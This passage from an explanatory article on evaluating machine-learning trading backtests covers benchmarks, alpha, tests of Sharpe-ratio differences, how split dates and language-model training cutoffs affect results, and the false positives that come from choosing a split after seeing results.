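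Shuffling individual days would break up the strategy's holding periods, turning a strategy that trades once a month into one that trades every few days, with higher costs and a different pattern of risk. An alternative is to shift the whole sequence of positions by a random number of days and move any that run past the end to the beginning. This preserves nearly all the trades and holding periods. The method has little statistical power when a strategy changes position only a few times in the test window, because many of the shifted sequences are almost the same.

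With several assets, a strategy also has to choose what to buy. Chan and Lee handle this by separating the choice of assets from exposure and timing. They applied the method to a strategy that rotated weekly among six funds from 2018 to 2025:

| Source of return above cash | Percentage points a year | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Average exposure | 4.00 | 0.85 to 7.04 |
| Timing of exposure | 0.54 | −2.35 to 3.45 |
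| Choice of funds | −3.05 | −5.52 to −0.57 |
| Trading costs | −1.76 | −2.12 to −1.41 |
| Total | −0.26 | −4.29 to 3.82 |

The strategy's only clear gain was the 4 points a year from its average exposure of 31%, which means the funds themselves earned about 13% a year more than cash. If they had earned 8% less than cash, the same exposure would have lost about 2.5 points. The timing estimate is too imprecise to show whether the strategy had any skill, because its interval is almost six points wide even with eight years of daily data.

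Chan and Lee also built a comparison portfolio that matched the strategy's exposure each week but began with equal amounts in the six funds and let their proportions drift. After its own trading costs, its Sharpe ratio was 0.67, compared with −0.04 for the strategy. Because both portfolios changed their exposure together, the gap reflects the choice of funds, not the timing. In a second study, Chan and Lee compared the four trading rules with equally weighted portfolios on two sets of funds. Seven of the eight differences in average return were not statistically significant, and the eighth was negative.

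The split date also determines the interest rates in the test period. The rotation strategy grew faster in 2022–2025 than in 2018–2021 but had a lower Sharpe ratio. Higher interest rates are a likely reason, since they raised both the income on its uninvested cash and the risk-free return that the Sharpe ratio subtracts.

### Regression alpha and the information ratio

A regression of the strategy's excess returns on the market's gives another way to remove the effect of exposure:

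$$e_t = \alpha + \beta\,x_t + \varepsilon_t.$$

Beta measures how much the strategy's return tends to move when the market moves by one percentage point. Alpha is the average return left after subtracting beta times the market's return. For the random model, the expected beta is 0.75 and the expected alpha is zero in both windows, so the regression, unlike the Sharpe ratio, correctly indicates that the model has no skill.

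Alpha is hard to estimate, though. The random model's returns have 6.9% a year of volatility that the market does not explain, so the standard error of its annual alpha is 6.9 percentage points after one year and 3.1 after five. An observed alpha of 3% a year would need about 14 years of data to pass a one-sided 5% test.

Alpha can also differ from the timing return. Beta gives more weight to days with large market moves, so a strategy that cuts its holdings in turbulent markets has a beta below its average exposure. If average exposure is 0.75 and beta is 0.60, alpha is 1.8 percentage points above the timing return when the market earns 12% and 1.2 points below it when the market loses 8%. Alpha from the regression therefore still depends partly on the test window.

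Pollok and Robik trained two kinds of neural network, a transformer and an LSTM (a type that carries a memory from one step to the next), to trade futures on three US stock indices. The transformer's Sharpe ratio was 0.80 and the LSTM's was 0.87, both significantly above zero, but holding the three contracts in equal weights gave 0.78. In a regression against that benchmark, the transformer had a beta of 0.63 and an insignificant alpha of 0.8% a year, while the LSTM had a beta of 0.50 and a significant alpha of 3.9%. Direct tests found no significant market timing. The transformer's result therefore came mostly from holding stocks in a period when they did well, while there is some evidence that the LSTM added a further gain.

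The simplest version of the information ratio divides a strategy's average return above its benchmark by the standard deviation of that difference, without adjusting for exposure. The random model's ratio against always-long is about −0.38 in the rising window and 0.25 in the falling one, because holding less of the asset than the benchmark lowers relative returns when prices rise and raises them when prices fall. Another version divides alpha by the volatility of the regression residuals $\varepsilon_t$, and its expected value for the random model is zero in both windows. Studies use the same name for both versions, so readers need to check which one a backtest reports.

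### Testing a difference between Sharpe ratios

An investor who wants to know whether a strategy has a higher Sharpe ratio than its benchmark needs a test of the difference. Showing that the strategy's ratio is significantly above zero is not enough, because the benchmark's may be too. Jobson and Korkie published the standard test in 1981, and Memmel corrected its variance formula in 2003. For independent normal returns, the standard error of the difference between two per-period ratios $\zeta_1$ and $\zeta_2$ is

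$$\text{se} \approx \sqrt{\frac{2-2\rho_{12}+\frac{1}{2}\left(\zeta_1^2+\zeta_2^2-2\,\zeta_1\zeta_2\,\rho_{12}^2\right)}{n}},$$

where $\rho_{12}$ is the correlation between the two return series. With daily data the terms in brackets are tiny. After annualising, a test of $y$ years has a standard error of about

$$\text{se}_{\text{annual}} \approx \sqrt{\frac{2\,(1-\rho_{12})}{y}}.$$

The more luck the two strategies share, the smaller the error. At a correlation of 0.8 it is 0.63 divided by the square root of the number of years, so an observed difference of 0.3 takes about 12 years to clear a one-sided 5% test. As with a single Sharpe ratio, detecting a true difference of that size reliably takes longer:

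| Correlation with the benchmark | Years needed if the observed difference is 0.3 | Years needed to pass 80% of the time if the true difference is 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 137 |
| 0.5 | 30 | 69 |
| 0.8 | 12 | 27 |
| 0.9 | 6 | 14 |
| 0.95 | 3 | 7 |

Few machine-learning backtests have a test window of at least 12 years, so most cannot establish a Sharpe ratio advantage of 0.3 over always holding the asset.

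Ledoit and Wolf proposed a more robust test in 2008 for returns with fat tails or dependence over time, which applies a block bootstrap to both series together. Pollok and Robik also used a block bootstrap, on a portfolio of sixteen futures tested from 2011 to 2024. Their transformer had a Sharpe ratio of 0.55, against 0.52 for equal weighting, and the bootstrapped probability that it was better was only 59%. The probability was 68% against a trend-following rule with a ratio of 0.37, so even a gap of 0.18 over 14 years could easily be due to chance.

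### Market-neutral strategies

A market-neutral strategy balances its long and short positions so that its return does not depend on the market's direction. Always-long is the wrong comparison for such a strategy. If the strategy's Sharpe ratio is 0.3 in both windows, it loses to always-long in the rising window, where always-long has a ratio of 0.76, and beats it in the falling window, where always-long has a ratio of −0.50.

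Cash is the natural benchmark for a market-neutral strategy, which means testing whether the Sharpe ratio is above zero. Comparing the strategy with a simple market-neutral rule on the same stocks, such as buying recent winners and shorting recent losers, shows whether the machine-learning model adds anything. The strategy's neutrality is also worth checking, because holding equal amounts of money long and short does not guarantee it. If the stocks held long have an average beta of 1.3 and those held short average 0.9, the portfolio has a beta of 0.4 and gains when the market rises.

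A market-neutral strategy can be valuable even if its Sharpe ratio is below the market's. The best combination of two uncorrelated strategies has a Sharpe ratio equal to the square root of the sum of their squared ratios. For example, adding a strategy with a ratio of 0.4 to a market holding with a ratio of 0.5 gives 0.64.

Barendse and Cheng compared market timing with long-short portfolios built from the same forecasts of US stock returns. Their test period ran for 420 months, from January 1987 to December 2021, and covered about 2.86 million monthly stock returns. They refitted the models every year, following Gu, Kelly and Xiu. The nine forecasting methods ranged from simple regressions to neural networks with five hidden layers, and used 94 characteristics of each company and economic data. The timing strategies varied their holding of the S&P 500 in proportion to its forecast return.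 The long-short portfolios bought roughly the tenth of stocks with the highest forecasts and shorted the tenth with the lowest.

| Result across nine methods | Timing the S&P 500 | Long-short |
|---|---|---|
| Range of Sharpe ratios | 0.46 to 0.61 | −0.01 to 2.20 |
| Significantly above zero, conventional test | 9 | 7 |
| Significantly above zero, allowing for forecast errors | 6 | 7 |
| Significantly above all three passive benchmarks, both tests | 0 | 5 |

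The passive benchmarks were an equally weighted and a value-weighted index of US stocks, with Sharpe ratios of 0.52 and 0.56, and a version of the S&P 500, with 0.61. By the conventional test, all nine timing strategies had Sharpe ratios significantly above zero, but so did holding the index, and none of the nine significantly beat any of the three benchmarks. Two of the neural networks did significantly worse than the S&P 500 by the same test, but the difference was no longer significant after Barendse and Cheng allowed for errors in the forecasts.

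The long-short evidence is much stronger. The best method, a neural network with one hidden layer, had a Sharpe ratio 1.6 above that of the S&P 500, with a t-statistic of 5.5. Such a gap is hard to attribute to one favourable market, because the test covers 35 years and includes the crashes of 1987 and 2008. But the calculation deducts no trading costs, and the portfolios draw on an average of about 6,800 stocks a month, many of them small and expensive to trade or to short. The forecasts clearly contained information about which stocks would do better than others, though these results don't show how much of the gain an investor could have kept after costs.

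### The same strategies in different market periods

A split date also determines the mix of calm and turbulent months in the test. Chattopadhyay (2026), in *Portfolio Optimization Proxies under Label Scarcity and Regime Shifts*, trained four neural networks to imitate an optimiser that limits losses in the worst weeks. The networks chose weekly portfolios from 36 assets, mostly exchange-traded funds, over 2022–2026. Chattopadhyay also applied them to a second set of 36 assets, which included funds for single industries and for low-volatility stocks. The table gives the Sharpe ratios of the strongest and weakest of the four:

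| Assets | Network | High-volatility periods | Low-volatility periods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original set | Strongest | 1.49 | 2.21 |
| Original set | Weakest | 0.78 | 1.60 |
| Second set | Strongest | 3.56 | 1.56 |
| Second set | Weakest | 2.92 | 1.17 |

The networks did better in calm markets with the original assets and in turbulent markets with the second set, so a test window with more turbulent weeks would have lowered the Sharpe ratio on the original assets and raised it on the second set. Chattopadhyay suggests that the defensive funds in the second set let the networks shift into safer holdings. Results varied similarly in simulated markets, where the strongest network's average ratio ranged from 0.83 to 1.84 across three simulated histories, whose seeds also changed the division into training and test data.

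The high absolute figures deserve less weight. Chattopadhyay describes the 2022–2026 market as favourable and notes that the training data overlap with it. The formula also does not subtract the return on cash, which raises the Sharpe ratio by 0.5 for a portfolio with 8% volatility when cash pays 4%. The table compares the networks only with one another, so readers cannot tell how much of the performance came from skill and how much would have come from passively holding the same assets.

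Strategies based on large language models have been tested over a much longer period. In *Can LLM-based Financial Investing Strategies Outperform the Market in Long Run?*, Li, Kim and colleagues (2025) re-examined two trading agents, FinMem and FinAgent, which read news and company filings as well as prices. They began with four well-known stocks over the six months from October 2022 to April 2023, for which earlier work had reported success. For Tesla, FinMem's published Sharpe ratio was 2.68, compared with −0.34 for always holding the stock. When Li and colleagues reran FinMem on that period, its ratio was 0.93 with one language model and 0.40 with another. Extending the test by only two months also changed the agents' results substantially.

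Over 2004–2024, or as much of it as each stock's data covered, the advantage mostly disappeared. On Tesla, FinMem's Sharpe ratio was 0.64, against 0.63 for always holding the stock. On Netflix, the ratios were 0.62 for holding, 0.29 for FinMem and −0.51 for FinAgent. Li and colleagues then tested wider sets of stocks drawn from past members of the S&P 500, including companies that later left the stock market. With randomly chosen stocks, the average ratio was 0.32 for holding, 0.09 for FinAgent and −0.25 for FinMem. Paired tests of these differences gave p-values below 0.001, which are probably too small because stocks tested in the same months share the same market. However, the direction of the differences was the same in every wider set of stocks.

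Regressions on the market gave no significant alpha for either agent. FinAgent's highest alpha estimate was 6.6% a year, on stocks that had recently risen, but its p-value was 0.35. The beta was 0.76, so someone who saw only the return could have mistaken market exposure for skill.

Li and colleagues also divided the calendar years by the return of the S&P 500, calling a year a bull market if the index gained at least 20% and a bear market if it lost at least 20%. In bull years, always holding had an average Sharpe ratio of 0.61, FinAgent 0.12 and FinMem −0.19. In bear years, the figures were −0.28, −0.38 and −0.97. Lower exposure alone cannot explain the bear-market results, because a model without skill that is sometimes in cash should have a ratio between zero and the market's before costs, and both agents did worse. FinMem traded heavily, with commissions five to nine times FinAgent's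 relative to its size, which accounts for some of its losses. However, the bear-market averages are based on very little data, because only 2008, when the S&P 500 fell 38%, clearly qualifies as a bear year. The index fell 19% in 2022. Both agents also ran on versions of GPT-4o, which newer language models have since overtaken, so the results are weak evidence about agents built on current models.

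A strategy's result can still depend on the test period even when it is compared with a good benchmark and has a significant alpha. Steven Edwards asked GPT-4o to play 100 investors with different philosophies, each of whom picked 50 US stocks, and formed a portfolio from the 50 most popular choices. The test covered 561 trading days from January 2024, after the end of the model's training data. According to QuantPedia's *Do LLM “Crowds” Produce Investment Signals?* (2026), which reprints the study's abstract, the portfolio weighted by company size returned 29.5% a year, against 15.3% for a fund that tracks the S&P 500. A regression on six factors gave an alpha of about 10% a year, with a t-statistic of 3.27.

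Edwards nevertheless doubts that the model has any skill at picking stocks. All 50 companies were members of the S&P 500, and a single neutral request, with no invented investors, produced 92% of the same names. The model had apparently listed the companies that the media mention most, many of them large technology firms whose prices rose sharply during the AI boom. The six factors did not fully capture that exposure, so the regression counted some of its return as alpha. An index of the largest technology companies would have been a closer match than the S&P 500. The t-statistic also cannot show how the same stocks would have done in a period when large technology companies fell behind, so Edwards recommends repeating the test in other market regimes.

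## How the split date changes what the model learns and which model is selected

Moving the split from the end of 2007 to the end of 2009 shifts the 2008 financial crisis from the test window into the training window. The model trained with the later split has parameters fitted to weeks of extreme volatility that were missing from the other model's training data, so the two may trade differently on every day from 2010 on.

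### More data or more relevant data

If the relation between signals and returns never changed, a longer training window would nearly always help, because more data make the estimates more precise. When the relation changes, a model trained on old data can learn patterns that no longer hold.

In a hypothetical example, a signal is +1 or −1 each day with equal probability. From 2006 to 2013, the asset's excess return on the following day averages 0.05% after a +1 and −0.05% after a −1. The relation reverses at the start of 2014 and stays reversed. Daily volatility is 1%. The model only has to learn the direction of the relation, which it estimates by averaging the signal times the next day's return over the training window. The strategy's true annual Sharpe ratio is 0.79 if the estimated direction is right and −0.79 if it is wrong.

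| Split date | Chance of the right direction, all data since 2006 | Chance of the right direction, last two years only | Expected Sharpe ratio, all data | Expected Sharpe ratio, last two years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2013 | 1% | 13% | −0.77 | −0.59 |
| End of 2015 | 7% | 87% | −0.69 | 0.59 |
| End of 2018 | 25% | 87% | −0.39 | 0.59 |
| End of 2021 | 50% | 87% | 0.00 | 0.59 |
| End of 2023 | 65% | 87% | 0.23 | 0.59 |

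Every test in the table takes place after the reversal, so the differences between rows come entirely from training. Moving the split from the end of 2013 to the end of 2015 changes the short-window model from probably losing money to probably making money. The long-window model reaches even odds only when the split is at the end of 2021. But if the relation had never reversed, the short window's two years of data would give the right direction only 87% of the time, compared with 99% for the long window's ten years.

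Capponi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Nonstationarity-Complexity Tradeoff in Return Prediction*, prove a general version of this trade-off. Their bound limits how far a model's mean squared error can exceed that of the best possible forecast. Apart from constant factors, it is

$$\mathcal{E}(\hat f)\;\lesssim\;\min_{f\in\mathcal F}\mathcal{E}(f)\;+\;\left(r_k(\mathcal F)+\frac{\log(1/\delta)}{n_k}\right)\;+\;\max_{\tau}\,\text{TV}(P_\tau,P_t),$$

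and it holds with probability $1-\delta$. The first term is the error that remains because even the best model of the chosen type $\mathcal F$ is too simple. The terms in brackets are the error from having too little data, where $n_k$ is the number of observations in a window of $k$ periods and $r_k$ is larger for more flexible models. The last term is the greatest distance between the market's distribution at the forecast date, $P_t$, and its distribution in any training period, $P_\tau$. A longer window shrinks the middle term and can only increase the last one.

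Flexible models need more data to reduce the middle term, so they depend more on old data. Capponi and colleagues calculate the window that minimises the bound in an example where the market drifts steadily. This window is longer for a flexible model than for a linear one, and faster drift shortens it for both. When the drift is four times as fast, the best window shrinks to half its length for the linear model and to 44% for the flexible one. If the drift is fast enough, the linear model forecasts better overall, even though it cannot represent the true relation.

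They also compared models on the returns of 17 US industries from 1990 to 2016. In each of the three recessions of that period, a linear model trained on the latest 64 months beat a random forest (an average of many decision trees) trained on all available data in more than half of the industries. This comparison changes both the model and the training window. The training data begin in September 1987, however, so in the 1990 recession both models were trained on the same months, and only the difference between the models can explain the result. In several other years, including 1994, 1996 and 2003, a random forest trained on 64 months beat one trained on all available data in at least half of the industries.

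An adaptive procedure that chose model and window together had a monthly Sharpe ratio of 0.33, compared with 0.30 for the best fixed window. Annualised, the ratios are about 1.14 and 1.04, a small difference compared with the chance variation in even a 27-year test. In the 2001 and 2008 recessions, the best long-window method forecast almost as accurately as the adaptive procedure.

In studies that rank stocks against one another, training on more history has helped on average. Chen, Hanauer and Kalsbach (2024) trained 1,056 models on US stocks in *Design Choices, Machine Learning, And The Cross-section Of Stock Returns*. Models trained on expanding windows, which keep all past data, earned 0.20 percentage points a month more than those trained on rolling windows, which drop the oldest data, according to Quantpedia's *Design Choices in ML and the Cross-Section of Stock Returns*.

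The benefit of a longer training window depends on the type of model. Quantpedia's *The Impact of Methodological Choices on Machine Learning Portfolios* summarises a study of 1,152 strategies by Lalwani, Meshram and Jindal. Longer windows raised the average monthly return from 0.87% to 1.41% for neural networks, but only from 1.41% to 1.45% for boosted trees, which add up the predictions of many small decision trees. Boosted trees did well with five years of data, while neural networks needed at least 15 years to match them. An early split date can therefore make neural networks look worse than boosted trees because it leaves the networks too little training data.

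### Signals that fade

A relation can also weaken without reversing. Researchers publish a signal, investors start to trade on it, and their trades remove much of the profit. A model trained on the earlier years then predicts higher returns from the signal than it still produces. A later split date also moves the profitable years out of the test window.

Early machine-learning studies of daily stock trading reported very large profits. Fischer and Krauss (2018), in *Deep learning with long short-term memory networks for financial market predictions*, forecast the direction of S&P 500 stocks from 1992 to 2015. Their networks earned 0.46% a day with a Sharpe ratio of 5.8, before trading costs. Chance cannot explain a ratio that high over more than two decades, but an average for the whole period does not show what a test starting near its end would have found. Krauss, Do and Huck (2016), in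 *Deep neural networks, gradient-boosted trees, random forests*, had already noted that profits on S&P 500 stocks were declining in recent years. In a press release on idw, a German science news service, the researchers assumed the growing use of artificial intelligence in trading may have caused the decline.

Azevedo, Hoegner and Velikov, in *The Expected Returns on Machine-Learning Strategies*, measured how much of a typical backtest survives more realistic conditions. They trained nine models on up to 320 anomalies, which are company characteristics that past studies had linked to later stock returns. The strategies bought the tenth of stocks with the highest forecasts and shorted the tenth with the lowest. Azevedo, Hoegner and Velikov started with a test from 2000 to 2021 that used every anomaly and ignored trading costs. They then let the models use only anomalies that researchers had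 already published at the time, moved the start of the test to 2005, when trading was cheaper and faster, and finally subtracted costs. The table gives average monthly returns after each step:

| Strategy | Typical backtest | Published signals only | Test from 2005 | After trading costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of the nine models | 1.80% | 1.34% | 1.00% | 0.77% |
| Best model (LSTM, one layer) | 1.80% | 1.94% | 1.60% | 1.39% |
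| Worst model (feedforward network, two layers) | 1.90% | 0.69% | 0.41% | 0.16% |
| US stock market | 0.61% | 0.61% | 0.86% | 0.86% |

The average return falls by 57%, with cuts ranging from 23% for the best model to 92% for the worst. Using only published signals removes a kind of hindsight that a chronological split misses. A backtest of the year 2000 can use only prices from before 2000 and still rely on a signal that nobody had discovered yet. Only 137 of the 320 anomalies had been published by the end of 2004. In their introduction, Azevedo and colleagues name publication as the largest factor, but in their conclusion they name the later start date. Their table of returns supports publication as the largest factor.

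Moving the start date from 2000 to 2005 shows the effect of the start date by itself. The average strategy's return fell by 0.34 percentage points a month while the market's return rose by 0.25, so a weaker stock market cannot be the reason. If the trades from 2005 on were the same in both tests, the dropped years must have earned about 2.5% a month, two and a half times the average of the 17 years that followed. Fading signals are a plausible explanation, though the dropped period covers only five years and includes the collapse of technology stocks after 2000. Quantpedia reports similar patterns for the 1,056 models of Chen, Hanauer and Kalsbach. Restricting them to published signals cut returns by 0.52 percentage points a month, and all of them did worse in recent years, particularly after 2004.

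After costs, the best model's Sharpe ratio was 0.84. Over 17 years its standard error is about 0.24, which puts the true ratio roughly between 0.4 and 1.3. Most of the other strategies had lower ratios than the market. The LSTM models' lead came largely from the Great Recession, when they avoided the heavy losses that the linear and feedforward models suffered in 2009. A test starting in 2010 would have shown a much smaller lead.

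### Which model wins in the validation window

Picking the model with the highest validation Sharpe ratio is sound if the validation window resembles the period when the model will trade. An entry in a 2026 trading competition shows what can happen when the two periods differ.

*CLaC @ FinMMEval 2026 Task 3* (Neagu, Khan and Kosseim, 2026) describes an entry to a competition, part of the FinMMEval evaluation campaign, that required a daily decision to go long, flat or short in Bitcoin and in Tesla shares. The entry used reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error from rewards. The reward was the strategy's return minus the market's, so holding the asset gave a reward of zero. The training data ran to the end of 2022 and included several crashes, among them Bitcoin's falls of 83% in 2018 and 64% in 2022. Validation ran from January 2023 to the start of August 2024, and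 the test from August 2025 to 12 April 2026.

They compared four learning algorithms (DQL, DDPG, PPO and PG) and tried 180 configurations of each on each asset. They used the validation Sharpe ratio to choose both the configuration and the stage of its training to use. They checked this ratio every 50 episodes during training, which lasted at most 2,000 episodes, so the search could produce up to 7,200 validation scores for each algorithm and asset.

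| Model | Bitcoin, validation | Bitcoin, test | Tesla, validation | Tesla, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DQL | 2.11 | −0.55 | 3.29 | 1.38 |
| DDPG | 1.87 | 0.23 | 2.03 | 1.44 |
| PPO | 1.58 | −0.85 | 1.75 | 0.24 |
| PG | 1.43 | −0.33 | 1.21 | 0.55 |
| Always long | 1.95 | −0.87 | 1.24 | 0.61 |

Bitcoin gained 289% in the validation window and lost 34% in the test window. DQL had the highest Sharpe ratio in validation, 2.11, but its ratio fell to −0.55 in the test, where it ranked third of four models. DDPG, which ranked second in validation, was the only model to make money in the test. Tesla rose in both windows, and the two best models in validation were also the two best in the test.

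Neagu and colleagues attribute the failure on Bitcoin to the change in the market. A rising validation window favours models that are usually long, whether or not they have skill. For example, a model that goes long on a random 90% of days and short on the rest has about 0.8 times the market's Sharpe ratio, while one that goes long on a random 60% has about 0.2 times. In Bitcoin's validation window, their expected Sharpe ratios would be 1.56 and 0.39. Timing skill could add a full point to the second model's ratio, and it would still score lower than the first. In the test window, the same two models without skill would score −0.70 and −0.17.

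The evidence for this explanation is thin, however. DQL's ratio fell by 2.66 between the two windows, but that of always holding Bitcoin fell by 2.82, so DQL's drop is weak evidence of how well the validation window ranked the models. The gap of 0.78 between DQL and DDPG in the test is more relevant to the ranking. But the test lasted only about eight months, so the standard error of that gap would be about 0.76 even if the two strategies' returns had a correlation of 0.8. The success on Tesla is no more conclusive, because a random ordering of four models would put the right two on top one time in six. All the ratios exclude trading costs, following the competition's rules.

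Neagu, Khan and Kosseim had decided beforehand to enter the model with the best validation ratio, so they kept DQL even though DDPG did better in their own test. Switching would have turned the test data into a second validation window. They suggest validating on several successive periods, which they lacked the time to do. With earlier split dates that started validation in January 2022, the models would have been selected on a period that included Bitcoin's 64% fall, but that fall would have been missing from the training data.

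The choice of model matters more when the candidates differ widely. Chen and colleagues built 1,056 models from every combination of choices on seven design decisions, including the algorithm, the forecast target and the training window. Over the same test months, from 1987 to 2021, the models' annual Sharpe ratios ranged from 0.08 to 1.82. A dollar invested at the start would have become $0.94 with the worst design and $2,652 with the best. These returns are before trading costs, according to *Better by design* (2024), a summary from Robeco, the asset manager that employs Hanauer.

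The spread in returns across designs was 1.59 times the ordinary standard error. Chen, Hanauer and Kalsbach kept the sample period fixed, so none of this spread comes from changing the test dates. If a new split date changes which design is selected on the validation window, the change of design can therefore alter the result more than the change of test months. Nobody could have known in 1987 which design would perform best, so a developer should not expect to earn the best figure.

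### The training cutoff of a language model

A strategy that uses a pretrained language model has a second split date that the researcher does not set. This is the model's training cutoff, the date when its training text ends. That text may include news reports, price tables and later explanations of why a share rose or fell. If the backtest covers dates before the cutoff, the model may already have been trained on the outcomes, even when the researcher supplies only news that was available on each simulated day.

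*Profit Mirage* (Li, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) tested five trading agents, including FinMem and FinAgent, on Nasdaq-100 stocks. All five ran on GPT-4o, which had a training cutoff of October 2023. One test covered April to September 2021, before the cutoff, and the other covered July to December 2024, after it. The market gained 13.8% in the earlier period and 13.4% in the later one, but the agents' Sharpe ratios were 51% to 62% lower in the later period and their total returns were 50% to 72% lower.

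This fall is consistent with the agents having relied on memory, but it does not prove that they did. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Evaluating LLM Trading Agents* that market conditions also differ between a window before the cutoff and one after it. Two periods with equal market returns can still differ in volatility, interest rates and which stocks did best. The fall could also be due to chance, because the difference between two independent six-month Sharpe ratios has a standard deviation of about 2.0. Much of that chance variation is common to all five agents, because they use the same language model on the same stocks. The agents' designers may also have tuned them to earlier markets. Xu and colleagues note that FinMem's designers chose the risk setting that gave the highest return in the test itself, which can inflate old results even without memorisation.

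Li, Zeng and colleagues provide more direct evidence in three further experiments. They asked three language models 2,000 questions about past prices and market events. The models scored an average of 85% on prices on particular dates and 93% on the effects of events. They had clearly memorised a great deal, though this does not show that the agents used it when trading. In another experiment, the researchers altered the agents' inputs, for example by removing important news or replacing prices with random ones, and between 69% and 82% of the predictions stayed the same. Memory could explain this, but so could a general tendency to recommend buying.

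The third experiment kept the test days fixed and changed only the training data. It measured the accuracy of two small language models on the first half of 2022, before and after further training on data about the 30 Dow Jones stocks from 2020 to 2022. Accuracy rose from 52% to 72% for one model and from 55% to 77% for the other. On data outside the training set, accuracy fell by about a fifth. Differences between markets cannot explain the gain, because the test days were the same. The gain shows how much overlap between training and test data can inflate a result, although this kind of focused extra training probably causes stronger memorization than the original training on general text.

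Comparing two language models with different training cutoffs could separate the effect of memory from that of market conditions in a trading test. Suppose the newer model's Sharpe ratio is 0.8 higher than the older one's in a period that only the newer model's training data cover, but only 0.3 higher in a period after both cutoffs. This suggests that the newer model is somewhat better in general and that the other 0.5 is probably due to memory. If the periods last a year or less, however, a difference of 0.5 would be hard to distinguish from chance.

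Testing only after the cutoff removes most of this problem but leaves little data. *CLQT* (Qu and Chen, 2026), a benchmark for agents that manage portfolios, sets the test period according to each model's cutoff. A model with a cutoff more than two years back gets a two-year test, and one with a cutoff one to two years back gets a one-year test. In the main experiment, all five models traded from 16 June 2025 to 12 June 2026. The most recent cutoff among them was June 2025, so a common window could hardly have started earlier.

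The US stock market rose 27% in that year and never fell more than 8.9% below its previous high, and conditions were stressful in only four or five of the 26 trading rounds. Qu and Chen also removed parts of the system one at a time, such as its memory or its news feed. Each removal raised the average Sharpe ratio, by between 0.09 and 0.66. They treat these gains as noise because repeated runs of an unchanged system varied by about 0.42. They add that components meant for a crisis have little chance to help in a calm, rising market.

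Newer models make the shortage of data worse because their later cutoffs leave a shorter clean test period. Qu and Chen also ran six newer models with simulated money in live markets, so the models could not have memorised the outcomes. That test had 18 valid trading days, for which the standard error of an annual Sharpe ratio is about 3.7, and they treated its returns as only indicative. An older model has a longer clean test period, which may include a bear market, but few developers would still choose to trade with it.

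## What happens when the split date is chosen after seeing the results

Split mining means trying several split dates and reporting only the best result. It gives a strategy without skill several chances to be lucky.

Suppose a strategy has a true Sharpe ratio of zero and makes the same trades whatever the split date. A researcher tests it on the last five, four, three, two and one years of the data, each time checking whether its Sharpe ratio is significantly above zero in a one-sided 5% test. The chance of at least one false positive is about 13%. This is lower than the 23% for five tests on separate data because the test periods overlap.

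Even an honest developer can mine split dates. The developer might get a poor result for a test starting in January 2020, decide that the pandemic made that year unrepresentative, and start the test in 2021 instead. The reason may be sensible, but the developer would probably not have looked for it if the first result had been good.

The choice of split date can depend on past results even when each researcher tries only one date. Hansen and Timmermann (2012) point out in *Choice of Sample Split in Out-of-Sample Forecast Evaluation* that researchers may collectively have tried many splits and influenced one another's choices. If the splits that gave good results become customary, a newcomer who copies the split of a well-known study benefits from other people's search.

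Conventions for splitting data vary enough that a researcher could easily choose a split date after seeing the results. Some economists use the first 20 years of data for estimation, and others keep the last 10 or 20 years for testing. *Out-of-Sample Forecast Tests Robust to the Choice of Window Size* (Rossi and Inoue, 2012) lists the training windows in well-known studies of exchange rates, which range from 93 to 216 months for monthly data and from 42 to 104 quarters for quarterly data.

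### How many false positives a search produces

Hansen and Timmermann calculated the effect of split mining for a common forecasting test that compares a simple forecast, such as the average of all past returns, with a regression that adds one or more predictors. At each date, the researcher estimates both on all the data so far and forecasts the next value. The split date determines when scoring starts, so moving it changes which forecasts count but not the forecasts themselves.

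Write $\rho$ for the share of the $n$ observations that come before the split, $\tilde y_t$ for the simple forecast of $y_t$, $\hat y_t$ for the forecast with the extra predictors, and $\hat\sigma^2$ for the estimated variance of the regression's errors. The test statistic is

$$T(\rho)=\frac{1}{\hat\sigma^2}\sum_{t=\rho n+1}^{n}\left[(y_t-\tilde y_t)^2-(y_t-\hat y_t)^2\right].$$

It is positive when the extra predictors reduced the squared errors. If one useless predictor is added and the error variance is constant, then in large samples $T(\rho)$ has the same distribution as

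$$\sqrt{1-\rho}\,\left(Z_1^2-Z_2^2\right)+\log\rho,$$

where $Z_1$ and $Z_2$ are independent standard normal variables. The term $\log\rho$ is negative because estimating a useless coefficient makes the forecasts slightly worse on average. The distribution depends on $\rho$, so the same value of $T$ can be significant at one split and insignificant at another. Hansen and Timmermann therefore convert each statistic into a p-value, $p(\rho)$, and take the smallest one:

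$$p_{\min}=\min_{0.1\le\rho\le0.9}p(\rho).$$

A researcher who mines the split reports $p_{\min}$ as if it came from the only split tried. To measure the error this causes, Hansen and Timmermann simulated 10,000 histories in which the extra predictors were useless. The table shows how often at least one split gave a significant result:

| Extra predictors | Nominal 1% test | Nominal 5% test | Nominal 10% test |
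|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.7% | 15% | 26% |
| 2 | 4.5% | 17% | 31% |
| 3 | 5.5% | 20% | 34% |
| 5 | 5.5% | 22% | 38% |

Searching all these splits gives about as many false positives at the 5% level as running three independent tests if the model has one predictor, or five tests if it has five. Even a search limited to splits between 80% and 90% of the sample raises the false positive rate from 5% to over 10%.

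A stricter significance threshold corrects for choosing the split after seeing the results. With one extra predictor, the smallest p-value has to be below about 1.3% to keep the false-positive rate at 5%, and below 2.9% to keep it at 10%. These thresholds are calculated for a search over every split from 10% to 90%, so they are too strict for a researcher who tried only two or three. But they can be used without knowing how many splits the researcher, or the whole field, tried.

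### Why false positives cluster at late splits

In the simulations with a useless predictor, the smallest p-value most often came from a split between 80% and 90% of the sample. A search among late splits has more nearly independent chances to find a lucky result, because the test windows share a smaller fraction of their data. Moving the split from 10% to 20% of the sample removes only a ninth of the test data, while moving it from 80% to 90% removes half. By the square-root rule for overlapping windows, the correlation between the two results is about 0.94 for the early pair of splits and about 0.71 for the late pair.

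Real predictability is easier to detect with an early split, because a longer test period provides more evidence. Hansen and Timmermann show that an extra predictor with an effect of size $c$ adds $c^2\sqrt{1-\rho}$ to the rescaled test statistic, an amount that shrinks as the split moves later. The smallest p-value rarely came from a late split when the effect was strong, but it still usually did when the effect was weak, because chance still dominated the results.

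A model that succeeds only with a late split is therefore suspect, but its success is not necessarily a fluke. The calculation assumes that the relation between predictor and returns stays the same. If the relation appeared only recently, a late split might be the only one that shows it clearly.

### Predicting the US stock market from every split date

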